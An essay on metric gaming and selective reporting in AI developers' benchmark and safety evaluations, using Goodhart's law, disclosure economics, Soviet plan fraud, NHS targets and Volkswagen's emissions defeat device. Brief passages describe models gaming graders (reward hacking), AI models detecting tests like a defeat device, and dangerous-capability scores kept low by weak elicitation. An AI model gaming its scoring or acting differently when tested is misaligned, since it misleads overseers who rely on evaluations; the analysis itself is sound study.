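# Metric gaming and selective reporting in AI developers' capability and safety evaluations

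## How a measure fails as a target, and how a true report can mislead

AI developers test their own models and publish many of the results. Most of the published numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models on the same work. Customers, investors and governments read the scores, so developers can gain or lose from the results of tests they choose, run and report themselves.

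Suppose a developer announces that its new model solved 80 per cent of the problems on a programming benchmark. The number can be accurate and still mislead. The model's training data may have included the benchmark's problems and answers, which researchers call contamination, and the model may do much worse on new problems. Even without contamination, the developer may have run the test five times under different settings, got scores between 60 and 80, and reported only the 80.

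The memorised answers are a case of metric gaming, which means raising a measured score in ways that do not raise, or that lower, the quality the score stands for. Printing only the best run is selective reporting, which means choosing which results, settings or versions to publish according to how they look. Gaming changes the thing measured, while selective reporting changes only what other people see of it, so the two need different remedies. A fresh set of secret problems would expose the memorised answers but not the four missing runs, and requiring developers to publish every run would reveal the missing runs but not reduce contamination.

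### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the problem with targets, comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point since about 1969. The best-known form of Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell applied this to schools in 1976. He thought achievement tests may work well as indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but when scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose their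 value as indicators and the teaching suffers.

Most people know the idea as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote that sentence in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities, condensing a formulation by Keith Hoskin.

The wordings make different claims. Goodhart's regularity can collapse without anyone cheating, whereas Campbell was writing about people who distort a process because decisions depend on a number. Strathern's version drops Goodhart's "tend to". Taken literally, it would make every widely watched benchmark worthless, which is too strong, as the mathematics of the simplest case will show.

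In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy (the measure standing in for the goal) to collapse. They sort these effects into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They concede that the older laws were never stated formally, so their categories do not match what the original writers had in mind. The variants often occur together, but they are worth separating because each makes a benchmark unreliable in a different way.

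### The four variants, on a benchmark

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model the measured score $M$ equals the true quality $G$ plus a random error, so anyone who selects for a high $M$ selects for lucky errors along with quality. Take a benchmark on which the true ability of models averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and on which luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. (Luck here might mean which questions the test's designers happened to include.) If both follow the normal distribution, the best estimate of a model's ability given its score is

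$$E[G \mid M] = 50 + \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2}(M - 50) = 50 + 0.8\,(M - 50).$$

A model that ranks first with a score of 80 has an expected ability of 74. The extra six points would tend to disappear on a fresh test of the same difficulty, even though nobody did anything wrong.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the one that seems easiest to beat, since the formula corrects for it by applying Bayes' rule. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the one variant that nobody can avoid. Both are right, because a reader can discount the winner's score by the proper amount but can't find out how much of that particular score was luck. The model that scored 80 is still probably better than the model that scored 70, so a noisy measure remains usable under selection pressure.

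That comfort depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. The effect is strong when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, so that huge errors are more common than exceptional quality. Among the top scores, $M$ and $G$ are then negatively correlated. This could happen on a leaderboard if luck moved most models' scores by a point or two while contamination raised a few by thirty. The contaminated models would fill the top places, and a buyer who took the highest scorer would do worse than one who picked from the upper middle.

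In extremal Goodhart, a measure works over the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Benchmarks can fail in a similar way near the maximum score. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the official key is wrong on five of them. Among models that score between 40 and 80, an extra point nearly always means an extra question solved. But a model that scores 99 must have matched at least four of the key's mistakes, most likely because the key was in its training data. *Embedded Agency* rates extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change comes abruptly as optimisation gets stronger.

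Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure, or on something correlated with it, in a way that doesn't improve the quality being measured. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who drills general test-taking skills, so that scores on two tests rise but agree less with each other. A developer might notice that capable models do well on multiple-choice exams and then train its model on thousands of exam-style questions. The model gets better at multiple choice but may not improve at much else. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the programs that grade a model's answers during training, gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a grading program may learn to reward length, and training a model with that program then produces longer answers that are no better.

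Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. In the textbook example, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started farming them, though Manheim and Garrabrant call this a supposed event. Soviet factory managers facing plan targets are a far better documented case. With benchmarks, the outsider who ranks models wants to find the best one, while the developer wants its own model to come first. The developer can use any of the other three mechanisms to get there, by entering many models so that one scores highest by chance, pushing a score into the range where it tracks errors in the answer key, or training a model on the test's format.

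The same act can therefore count as causal or adversarial depending on whose measure it spoils, a point Manheim and Garrabrant make in a footnote about a teacher who alters grades. A developer that uses a benchmark in-house to guide training, and accidentally contaminates it, has misled itself. If it then publishes the score, it also misleads its customers, and it now has a reason not to look too hard for the contamination. Much benchmark gaming seems to come from having little incentive to check a flattering score, rather than from a plan to deceive.

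The second party can be the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left such cases out in 2022 because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate the grader, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable ones. Models have since become capable enough to manipulate graders, and researchers now call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

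### Why silence ought to give a bad result away

A developer that has not gamed any measure still chooses which results to report. Economists have argued that this kind of choice should matter less than one would think. Versions of the argument appear in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981).

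Both start from a seller who knows the quality of a product and cannot lie about it, but may keep quiet or be vague. Under Grossman's loose standard of truthfulness, a seller can say nothing, or can tell a buyer that a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce. The worry is that sellers of bad goods will keep quiet and pass for average.

According to what economists call the unravelling argument, firms can't hide poor quality by staying silent. Suppose five AI firms have models with quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm knows its own model's quality and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five numbers but not which firm has which, and they pay one unit of money per expected point of quality.

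If all five firms keep quiet, buyers pay each of them the average, 3. The firms with 4 and 5 can get more by publishing, so they do. Buyers now know that the silent firms have 1, 2 and 3, so they pay each of them only 2. The firm with 3 then publishes, which lowers the average for the remaining two to 1.5, so the firm with 2 publishes as well. Only the firm with 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer what it has.

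Vagueness unravels in the same way, even without competition. Grossman imagines a single seller of boxed apples who announces that a box holds at least six. Buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. In Milgrom's version, a salesman can conceal any of several pieces of data about his product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever is missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by showing everything.

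Grossman was writing about laws that require sellers to disclose particular facts, as distinct from laws against fraud. If unravelling works, a ban on lying is enough and a duty to disclose adds nothing. If it works in AI, readers could treat every missing benchmark result as a poor score, and developers would soon publish the missing results.

The conditions are demanding, however. Milgrom requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect any withholding. Grossman adds that outsiders must be able to check the claim cheaply afterwards. A claim that a box contains ten oranges meets that condition. A promise that a product will make the buyer happy doesn't, and neither does a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" has no agreed meaning. AI announcements contain claims of both kinds. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a public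 benchmark and compare the result with the reported percentage, but no one can check a claim that the model is its maker's most thoughtful yet.

### What stops the unravelling

Disclosure is often costly. Zhu's lecture slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, summarise Robert Verrecchia's model, which adds such a cost. A manager sees a signal about the firm's true value and releases it only if it lies above some threshold, and investors with rational expectations cannot force the manager to disclose the rest. If publishing costs each of the five firms 1.2 units, the firm worth 5 still publishes, because the 3.8 it keeps is more than the average of 3. Investors then pay only 2.5 for a firm that stays silent, so the firm worth 4 publishes and keeps 2.8. That lowers the price of a silent firm to 2, but the firm worth 3 would keep only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent, and investors price all three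 remaining firms at 2.

Disclosing a result might take up an AI developer's staff time in the week of a launch, hint to rivals how it trained the model, or, for a weapons test, reveal details that could help someone build a weapon. These are good reasons for silence, but a reader cannot tell whether a silent developer has one of them or is hiding a bad score. Zhu's slides also connect the disclosure model to delays in company accounts: if the drawbacks of disclosure shrink with time, the threshold for disclosing falls, and worse results come out later. By that reasoning, a late report is evidence of a middling or poor result, but only weak evidence, because the developer may have had a good reason to wait.

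The chain also breaks when outsiders don't know whether there is a result to withhold. It is hard for a firm to prove that it has no result, even though it could prove that it had one. Economists associate this mechanism with Ronald Dye's 1985 article *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which set out to explain why managers might withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business.

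Suppose that a firm is equally likely to have any of the five qualities and that there is an even chance it never ran the test, which makes ten equally likely cases. In five of them the firm is silent because it has no result, and the average quality is 3. If firms that know they have a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, there are seven silent cases with a combined quality of 18, and buyers pay a silent firm $18/7$, or about 2.57. That is more than a firm with a 2 would get by publishing, so it stays silent, while a firm with a 3 publishes. The two worst results are therefore never published, even though publishing is free and every buyer reasons perfectly, because buyers can't tell a firm that is hiding a result from one that never ran the test.

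Real buyers don't reason perfectly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it or stay silent, and a receiver then acted. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much a sender withheld was closely related to what that sender expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

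In the five-firm example, buyers who are suspicious but not suspicious enough might pay a silent firm 2.5. The firms with 1 and 2 then stay quiet, and buyers overpay those two by an average of one unit. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not suspicious enough when they lacked repeated feedback. People who repeatedly learn what was withheld may well become warier, but readers of AI announcements seldom find out, because a benchmark result that a developer leaves out usually stays unpublished. Professional investors and regulators may discount silence more heavily than the players in this laboratory game did.

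### What an AI test consists of

An AI evaluation gives its author a lot of choice, much of it in the harness, the software around a model during a test. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools, stores its notes, and limits how many attempts it gets. A benchmark score therefore reflects the model and the harness together, and the same model can score very differently in two different harnesses.

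Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show its full ability. They may rewrite the instructions many times, add tools, allow more computing time, or train the model further on similar tasks. This work has no natural end, so testers stop when they run out of time or money, or when they get a result they like.

The results appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or model report. Developers have largely decided what goes into it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine items, depending on how fully it covered them. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on their own limitations (1.30) and what they had tested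 (1.25), and lowest on the access and resources the testers had (0.35) and how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Even among four documents from Google DeepMind, average scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

If unravelling worked for these items, the developers with the best procedures would have described them in full and put pressure on the rest to follow. This had not happened by early 2025. The grades suggest that developers lost little by leaving these details out, as one would expect if readers were not penalising silence. They don't show that the gaps hid anything bad, since Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly a report described its procedure, and a report that admitted to having had no outside review could earn full marks.

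Some of the tests in a system card are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do harmful things, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. Several developers have tied promises to these tests by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold the model back.

A developer usually wants a high score on a test of ability, because it helps sell the model, and a low score on a test of danger, because a high one can bring extra safeguards and a later launch. There are exceptions, such as a security software company, which may be pleased to report that its model is good at hacking. The same choices about how to run a test affect both kinds of score. More attempts and better tools raise an ability score, while fewer attempts and hastily written instructions keep a danger score down.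 A danger score can be kept low without anyone intending it, because a tester who gets a reassuring result early has little reason to keep trying.

A reader can also conclude more from a high score than from a low one. A model can hardly reach a high score without having either the ability or the answers, but a missing tool or a short time limit can produce a low score as easily as real incapacity can. If a developer states only that its model fell below a threshold, a sceptical reader would assume that it fell just below, as with the seller's "at least six apples". To interpret a low danger score, a reader needs to know how hard the testers tried and what access and resources they had, which were among the items that the reports in Staufer and colleagues' sample covered least.

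## How Soviet managers met their plan targets

The Soviet Union set numerical targets for its enterprises for about sixty years, and the people who had to meet them also reported whether they had. Every factory and farm had a production quota, called the plan. In industry, construction and transport, the quota was usually a value in rubles at fixed prices, while for food and timber it was a weight or volume.

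A factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary, and in individual cases as much as 200 per cent. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) takes these figures from the American economist Joseph Berliner, whose 1957 book drew on interviews with Soviet emigrants. The rest of the management team shared in the bonus, so a director who missed the plan also let down his colleagues. Repeated failure could do lasting damage to his career.

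### Three responses to a target

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), which looked for the same behaviour in English hospitals, lists three well-documented problems of the Soviet system: ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortions.

A ratchet effect arises when planners base each year's target on the previous year's output. A director who could make 125 tractors against a plan of 100 had good reason not to, because next year's plan might then be 125. The economist Alec Nove wrote that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Industry could also bargain for easier targets before the plan was set. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, found in files from the 1930s that ministries negotiated their plans with Gosplan, the state planning commission, and fought to keep them as general as possible. Directors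 who lied about their output also seem to have had the ratchet in mind. The state paid generously for output above the plan, yet in the 16 fraud cases for which Harrison had the claimed percentage of the plan, no claim was below 100 per cent and the median was 100.9.

In a threshold effect, results cluster around the level that earns the reward. Producers below it work hard to reach it, while producers above it can let their performance slip without losing the reward. Bevan and Hood's example is the English ambulance service of the early 2000s, which had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some local services had managed only 40 per cent and improved a great deal, but managers aimed to meet the target, not to exceed it. The Soviet claims of just over 100 per cent also fit this pattern, since the bonus began at 100, and 16 cases are too few to distinguish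 the two motives.

Planners who try to reduce one of these effects tend to make the other worse. Setting each factory's target from its own past output keeps good factories from coasting, but gives every factory a reason to hold back this year. Setting one target for all factories removes that reason, but lets the good ones coast.

Output distortion means hitting a target by sacrificing something important that the target leaves out. The usual illustration is a nail factory with a target in tons that makes one gigantic nail. The image comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which contributors to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange date to 1954. A worker in the cartoon asks who needs such a nail, and his boss replies that what matters is that they fulfilled the plan. *Newsweek* placed a milder version of the story at a real factory in 1957, but no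 contributor could confirm it. They found a documented case in a book on Soviet planning. A chemical equipment factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and planners measured its output by weight. The book also describes a general problem of this kind with rolled metal.

### Why a bonus for volume can lower value

Output distortion doesn't require a lazy or dishonest manager. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out why with a model of an employer and a worker whose job has several parts. The worker chooses how much effort to give each part, and $t$ stands for the whole list of efforts. That effort costs the worker $C(t)$ and brings the employer a benefit $B(t)$. The employer can't see the effort itself, only noisy measurements of some parts of the job, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha$ for each unit measured.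 The best contract maximises

$$B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^{T} \Sigma\, \alpha,$$

given that the worker will respond with whatever effort suits him best. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income uncertain. It grows with his dislike of risk ($r$), the noise in the measurements ($\Sigma$) and the strength of the incentives ($\alpha$).

The central result appears even without the risk term. Suppose a foreman will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and finds all his tasks equally tiring, so he doesn't mind how he divides the time. His employer asks for 20 hours on volume and 20 on quality. If the value of the week's output is the square root of the hours on volume times the hours on quality, it is $\sqrt{20 \times 20} = 20$.

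The employer can count goods but can't measure their quality, so he offers a bonus for volume. The bonus makes the foreman willing to work longer than before, for 45 hours. An hour on quality tires him as much as an hour on volume but earns no bonus, so he would spend no time on quality if he could. Suppose an inspector rejects the very worst goods, which forces the foreman to spend 9 hours on quality. He spends the other 36 on volume, and the value of the output is $\sqrt{36 \times 9} = 18$, which is 10 per cent less than before the bonus. If volume is proportional to the hours spent on it, the count of goods has risen by 80 per cent.

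This employer would do better to pay a fixed salary than to offer a bonus, even a larger one. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed salary even when the employer could count some of the output. A reliable measure of quality would solve the problem. The employer could also divide the work between two people, paying a bonus to the one whose output he can count and a salary to the other.

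A bonus for volume can reduce quality if the two compete for the same working hours. If work on volume also improved quality, the bonus would raise both. Similarly, a benchmark would be a harmless target if developers could do well on it only by making a better model. Soviet managers could earn the bonus while letting quality fall, because planners rewarded volume heavily and never found a good way to measure quality.

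### What the archives show about false reports

Many Soviet managers lied about their output as well as neglecting quality, whereas the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model only neglects quality. Russians called the fictional goods in a plan report *pripiski*, or "add-ons", and the law treated them as deception of the state. Harrison models lying as another use of a manager's resources. In the model, producing and lying both get harder the more a manager does of them, so the easiest way to meet a quota is always to do some of each. The model also implies that a higher quota leads to more of both.

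Until the archives opened, Western scholars relied on censored newspapers and on interviews with emigrants, who mostly agreed that small deceptions were common and large ones rare. Berliner's informants told him that managers often "borrowed" output from the next month to fulfil this month's plan, but that inventing a figure was "a great crime" few risked. A former ministry official told later interviewers that no serious person falsified reports, because "everyone is checking up all the time". Most of these witnesses had held junior posts, since the authorities let only low-level staff emigrate, and they often knew of events secondhand.

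Harrison used two sets of secret records. The first begins with a government decree of July 1946, which ordered prosecutors and courts to stop treating plan fraud leniently. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and the justice ministries of the Soviet republics sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of them. The smaller republics' ministries summarized about three-quarters of their trials, but Russia's summarized only a quarter of its 121, and Harrison suspects that officials there chose the serious or complicated ones.

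The other set comes from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by members of the Communist Party. Most managers were members, and a court couldn't try them until the party had expelled them. In the late 1950s the commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year and investigated about 1,000. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 cases of plan fraud, 88 of which investigators considered substantiated. Nobody knows how the commission chose which complaints to pursue.

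The frauds in these records were large, covering an average shortfall of 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations. But only 10 trials and 29 investigations give a percentage, and officials probably singled out big frauds for attention, so we can infer little about the typical false report from these averages. The frauds that the party investigated had lasted between seven and eight months on average, which is evidence against the belief that large frauds were quickly exposed.

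Harrison thinks the emigrants were right that small deceptions were widespread. He points to surveys in which 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating data and 34 per cent admitted to lesser misconduct, such as dropping data points. If Soviet managers were at all similar, petty frauds must have far outnumbered serious ones, yet hardly any petty frauds appear in the files. He infers that the authorities overlooked nearly all of them. The inference is plausible, but it depends on an analogy with scientists that the files cannot confirm.

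Harrison sorts the party cases into four kinds of deception:

| Kind (Harrison's term) | How the manager covered the gap | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | Used workers, equipment or land that he had hidden from the planners | A cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields by using undeclared land (1958) | 5 |
| Coinsurance | Reported goods before making them, while the buyer kept quiet | Tank factory no. 255 reported its August output in full two weeks early (1943) | 21 |
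| Simple fraud | Counted goods that were substandard or imaginary | City leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks without floors, plaster, water or heating (1960) | 15 |
| Joint venture | Recorded sales that never took place, or sold the same goods twice, with the buyer as a partner | Farms in Ovruch, Ukraine, "sold" 2,000 tons of potatoes that they never delivered (1960) | 23 |

A few cases involved more than one kind, and Harrison left 31 unclassified.

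On 31 August 1943 the tank factory in the Urals city of Cheliabinsk reported to Moscow that it had fulfilled its August plan, although it didn't complete the plan until 15 September. That left too little time for September's tanks, and at the end of the month 44 per cent of the plan was still outstanding. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of the September plan. It finished the September tanks on 15 October, so it had no new output to report for the first half of that month. On 6 October the minister for the tank industry congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national contest between factories. The workers knew that the factory hadn't earned the prize and began to grumble, and Harrison thinks this is probably how the scheme came to light.

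In November 1960 the Ovruch farms were short of their potato quota, so the local state buying office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons to be shipped in the spring and paid them 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone. Under the agreement, the farms then bought the missing potatoes back from the office at the retail price of 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had met their plan, and the office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the proper margin. The farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine never got the potatoes.

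Many of these schemes required collusion, because a buyer who needed tanks or potatoes would soon notice that they hadn't arrived. The unravelling argument depends on outsiders being able to check claims easily. Soviet buyers could check with almost no effort, but they had quotas of their own and often gained more from a supplier's goodwill than from reporting him.

Higher officials also had reason to keep quiet, because fulfilled plans in their region or ministry counted towards their promotion. Local party, local government and ministry officials made up 92 of the 454 people accused in the party investigations (about a fifth), but only nine of the 163 defendants in the trials. Harrison takes this as a sign that prosecutors went easier on important people.

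The remaining check on managers was whistle-blowers, usually people inside the enterprise. Soviet leaders praised them in principle but did little to protect them. Whistle-blowers often wrote to distant authorities to complain about their immediate bosses, and retaliation was normal. When insiders did expose hidden reserves, it was because the manager had also angered the staff with other misconduct, such as corruption or nepotism.

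The penalties did little to deter anyone in ordinary years. During the campaign of 1946 and 1947, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people charged by January and sentenced four to death. Outside such campaigns, the party settled four cases out of five with a transfer or a milder penalty, usually a reprimand. Prosecution came up in about one case in seven. Harrison found no relation between the size of a fraud and its penalty.

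### Equal cheating

False reports inflate the level of output, but they needn't distort its growth rate. Nove argued in 1956 that there was no reason to think Soviet managers falsified more in one year than in another, so growth rates were probably about right. This became known as the law of "equal cheating". Similarly, if every AI developer inflated its scores by the same share, a ranking of their models would still be correct.

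Harrison's party cases don't support the idea that managers cheated equally at all times. The cases peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and fell to almost nothing after each peak. The size of the frauds suggests that these waves weren't only a result of investigators looking harder. In a crackdown, officials start to pursue offences they used to ignore, so the average recorded fraud should get smaller. In these files it got bigger, and each extra case in a year went along with a rise of more than 10 per cent in the value of a fraud. The commission also admitted in 1961 that it had given too little attention to warnings about false reports in agriculture.

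The waves are suggestive at best, because there are fewer than five cases a year on average and it is not known how the commission selected them. Harrison concludes that plan fraud probably did not bias Soviet growth rates over the long run, though it may have distorted them in particular years. On that reading, Nove was roughly right about growth over decades but wrong about the year-to-year changes that people at the time were watching.

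### The Riazan meat affair

The wave of 1960 included the one plan fraud that became a national scandal. In December 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched a campaign to match the United States in meat consumption per head by 1965, which required meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan, a rural province south-east of Moscow, promised huge increases. Khrushchev publicly endorsed his promises, and other regions then made their own.

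Reported deliveries rose sharply at first. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, and officials counted future deliveries as if they had already happened. Provinces also bought meat from one another and delivered it to the state again, so the same meat counted several times. A province could cover its shortfall this way as long as its neighbours had meat to sell, but not when every province tried it at once.

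The farms lost money because they bought at high retail prices and sold at low state prices. By October 1960, Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. Many could no longer pay their workers, some of whom stopped turning up. Meanwhile, the meat did not appear in the shops. The scandal broke in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders fell into disgrace, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Khrushchev's colleagues included the affair among their charges against him when they removed him in 1964.

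Harrison adds that cheating less might have done more harm. To come closer to his target honestly, Larionov would have had to slaughter even more of the herd, which would have left less meat for later years. When a target is impossible, a false report may do less damage than a sincere attempt to reach it, but the leader who set the target then goes on believing it was reasonable.

### Targets in the English health service

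Bevan and Hood asked whether similar targets would produce similar behaviour in a democracy. From 2001 the English Department of Health published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each trust (a public hospital or ambulance organisation). The ratings combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most. Managers of badly rated trusts faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal, so Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had the same kind of tax-funded health service without star ratings, which gave them a natural experiment.

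The English figures improved. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. In emergency departments the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using them.

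Much of this evidence came from the trusts whose ratings depended on it, but Bevan and Hood also collected what outside inspectors had found. In a third of ambulance trusts, staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. A graph of response times normally declines fairly smoothly, but in these trusts it had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening also varied, from less than 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

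Hospitals found several ways to meet the emergency targets. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside, because the four-hour clock had not yet started. Others brought in extra staff or cancelled operations during the measurement period. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed, and some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

Auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. In the most harmful case in Bevan and Hood's evidence, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without false figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

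Across these inquiries, between 7 and 33 per cent of trusts had gamed a target. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Some of it surely was, because the share of emergency patients who said in independent surveys that they had spent less than four hours in the department rose by 8 points, from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05. The official figures rose by about 18 points over roughly the same period. The gap between England and its neighbours in long waits is also hard to explain by lying alone, since auditors found deliberate misreporting at only three of 41 trusts.

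Later events support the view that targets can work. *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a London School of Economics account of research by its own professor, Bevan, reports that waiting times in Scotland eventually fell to match England's after the Scottish government held hospitals more strictly to targets. It recommends targets backed by sanctions where a measure captures something important and is hard to manipulate, and warns against them in fields like policing, where targets are only proxies. It lists ambulance response times as hard to manipulate, even though a third of trusts had altered theirs.

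### Four outcomes that look alike

When a trust reports that it has met a target, a minister can't tell from the report which of four things has happened. Bevan and Hood distinguish them as follows, and the English cases include examples of most of them.

1. All is well, and services without a target are as good as the minister would wish.
2. The trust has done well on the target by neglecting something else, as the large hospital did with follow-up appointments for its eye patients.
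3. The trust has met the wording of the target and defeated its purpose, as hospitals did when they renamed trolleys as beds.
4. The trust has missed the target and hidden the failure by manipulating the data, as ambulance staff did when they rewrote response times.

When a developer reports a high score on a programming benchmark, the same four explanations are possible. The model may be good at programming in general, or it may be good at the tested kind of problem and worse at everything else. It may have learned to pass the tests without writing useful programs, or the developer may have misreported the result.

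No single check tells all four apart. An audit of the records would reveal the altered response times but not the neglected eye patients, because their hospital had kept accurate records of its new appointments. Someone had to look at patients outside the target to discover the neglect, and visit the hospital to discover the renamed trolleys.

Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings, although the health service had many inspectors. They call this the "audit hole". They note that a suspicious reader might think ministers preferred not to look, because good figures reflected well on them too. Soviet supervisors had been in the same position as the managers they were supposed to check.

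They propose proper audits of the data, more visits in person, and some randomness in what inspectors measure and when, so that managers can't prepare for the exact test. When they were writing, the government was about to replace the star ratings with a system that relied more on self-assessment and readily available data, and less on site visits.

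## Products built to pass the test: Volkswagen's diesels and Intel's compiler

FTP-75, the official US pollution test for new cars, had none of the randomness that Bevan and Hood recommended. Car makers knew how fast the car would be driven at each second, because the test follows a published schedule of speeds. The schedule lasts 1,877 seconds, covers just under 18 kilometres and never goes much above 91 km/h. The car stands in a laboratory with its wheels turning on rollers (a dynamometer) while a driver follows the schedule and instruments analyse the exhaust.

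Carmakers ran this test on their own cars. They sent the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with a description of the engine and its emissions controls, and they couldn't sell a model until the agency had certified it. California's Air Resources Board issued its own certificates. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2015), a research organisation that compared this system with Europe's, reports that American regulators repeated the test for about 15 per cent of vehicles.

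### How the software detected a test

Volkswagen admitted in a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that it had used software to get its diesels through emissions tests. In 2006, its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides was about to take full effect. Their supervisors realised that they couldn't meet the limit with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, so the engineers wrote software with two modes. If the car's speed matched the test's published schedule, the emissions controls worked fully. Otherwise, the software made them much less effective.

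The EPA's later notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists other clues besides speed: the position of the steering wheel, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure.

Volkswagen had commercial reasons not to leave the emissions controls on. In its larger engines, the controls injected a urea solution into the exhaust. Injecting less on the road allowed a smaller tank, more boot space and longer intervals between services. Buyers notice these benefits but can't see nitrogen oxides, which regulators measured only in the laboratory.

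Some of the engineers objected in 2006, but their supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. Around 2012 some cars developed hardware failures. Engineers suspected that the software was mistaking ordinary driving for a test and keeping the cars in the cleaner mode too long, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take. They made the detection more accurate by relying more on the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and described it as an improvement.

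American law calls this a defeat device. The law allows some software that adjusts emissions controls, such as to protect an engine from damage or help it start, but the maker has to declare and justify each such feature. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) defines a defeat device by three elements, a detector, a switch and a gap between tested and ordinary performance, and applies the definition to AI models that recognise a test.

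### Three cars on the road

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The ICCT then paid West Virginia University to test cars certified to the stricter American limit. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for three diesels driven with a portable emissions measuring system on board. The university team rented two of the cars and got the third from a private owner. The tests covered five routes in California, and one car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle.

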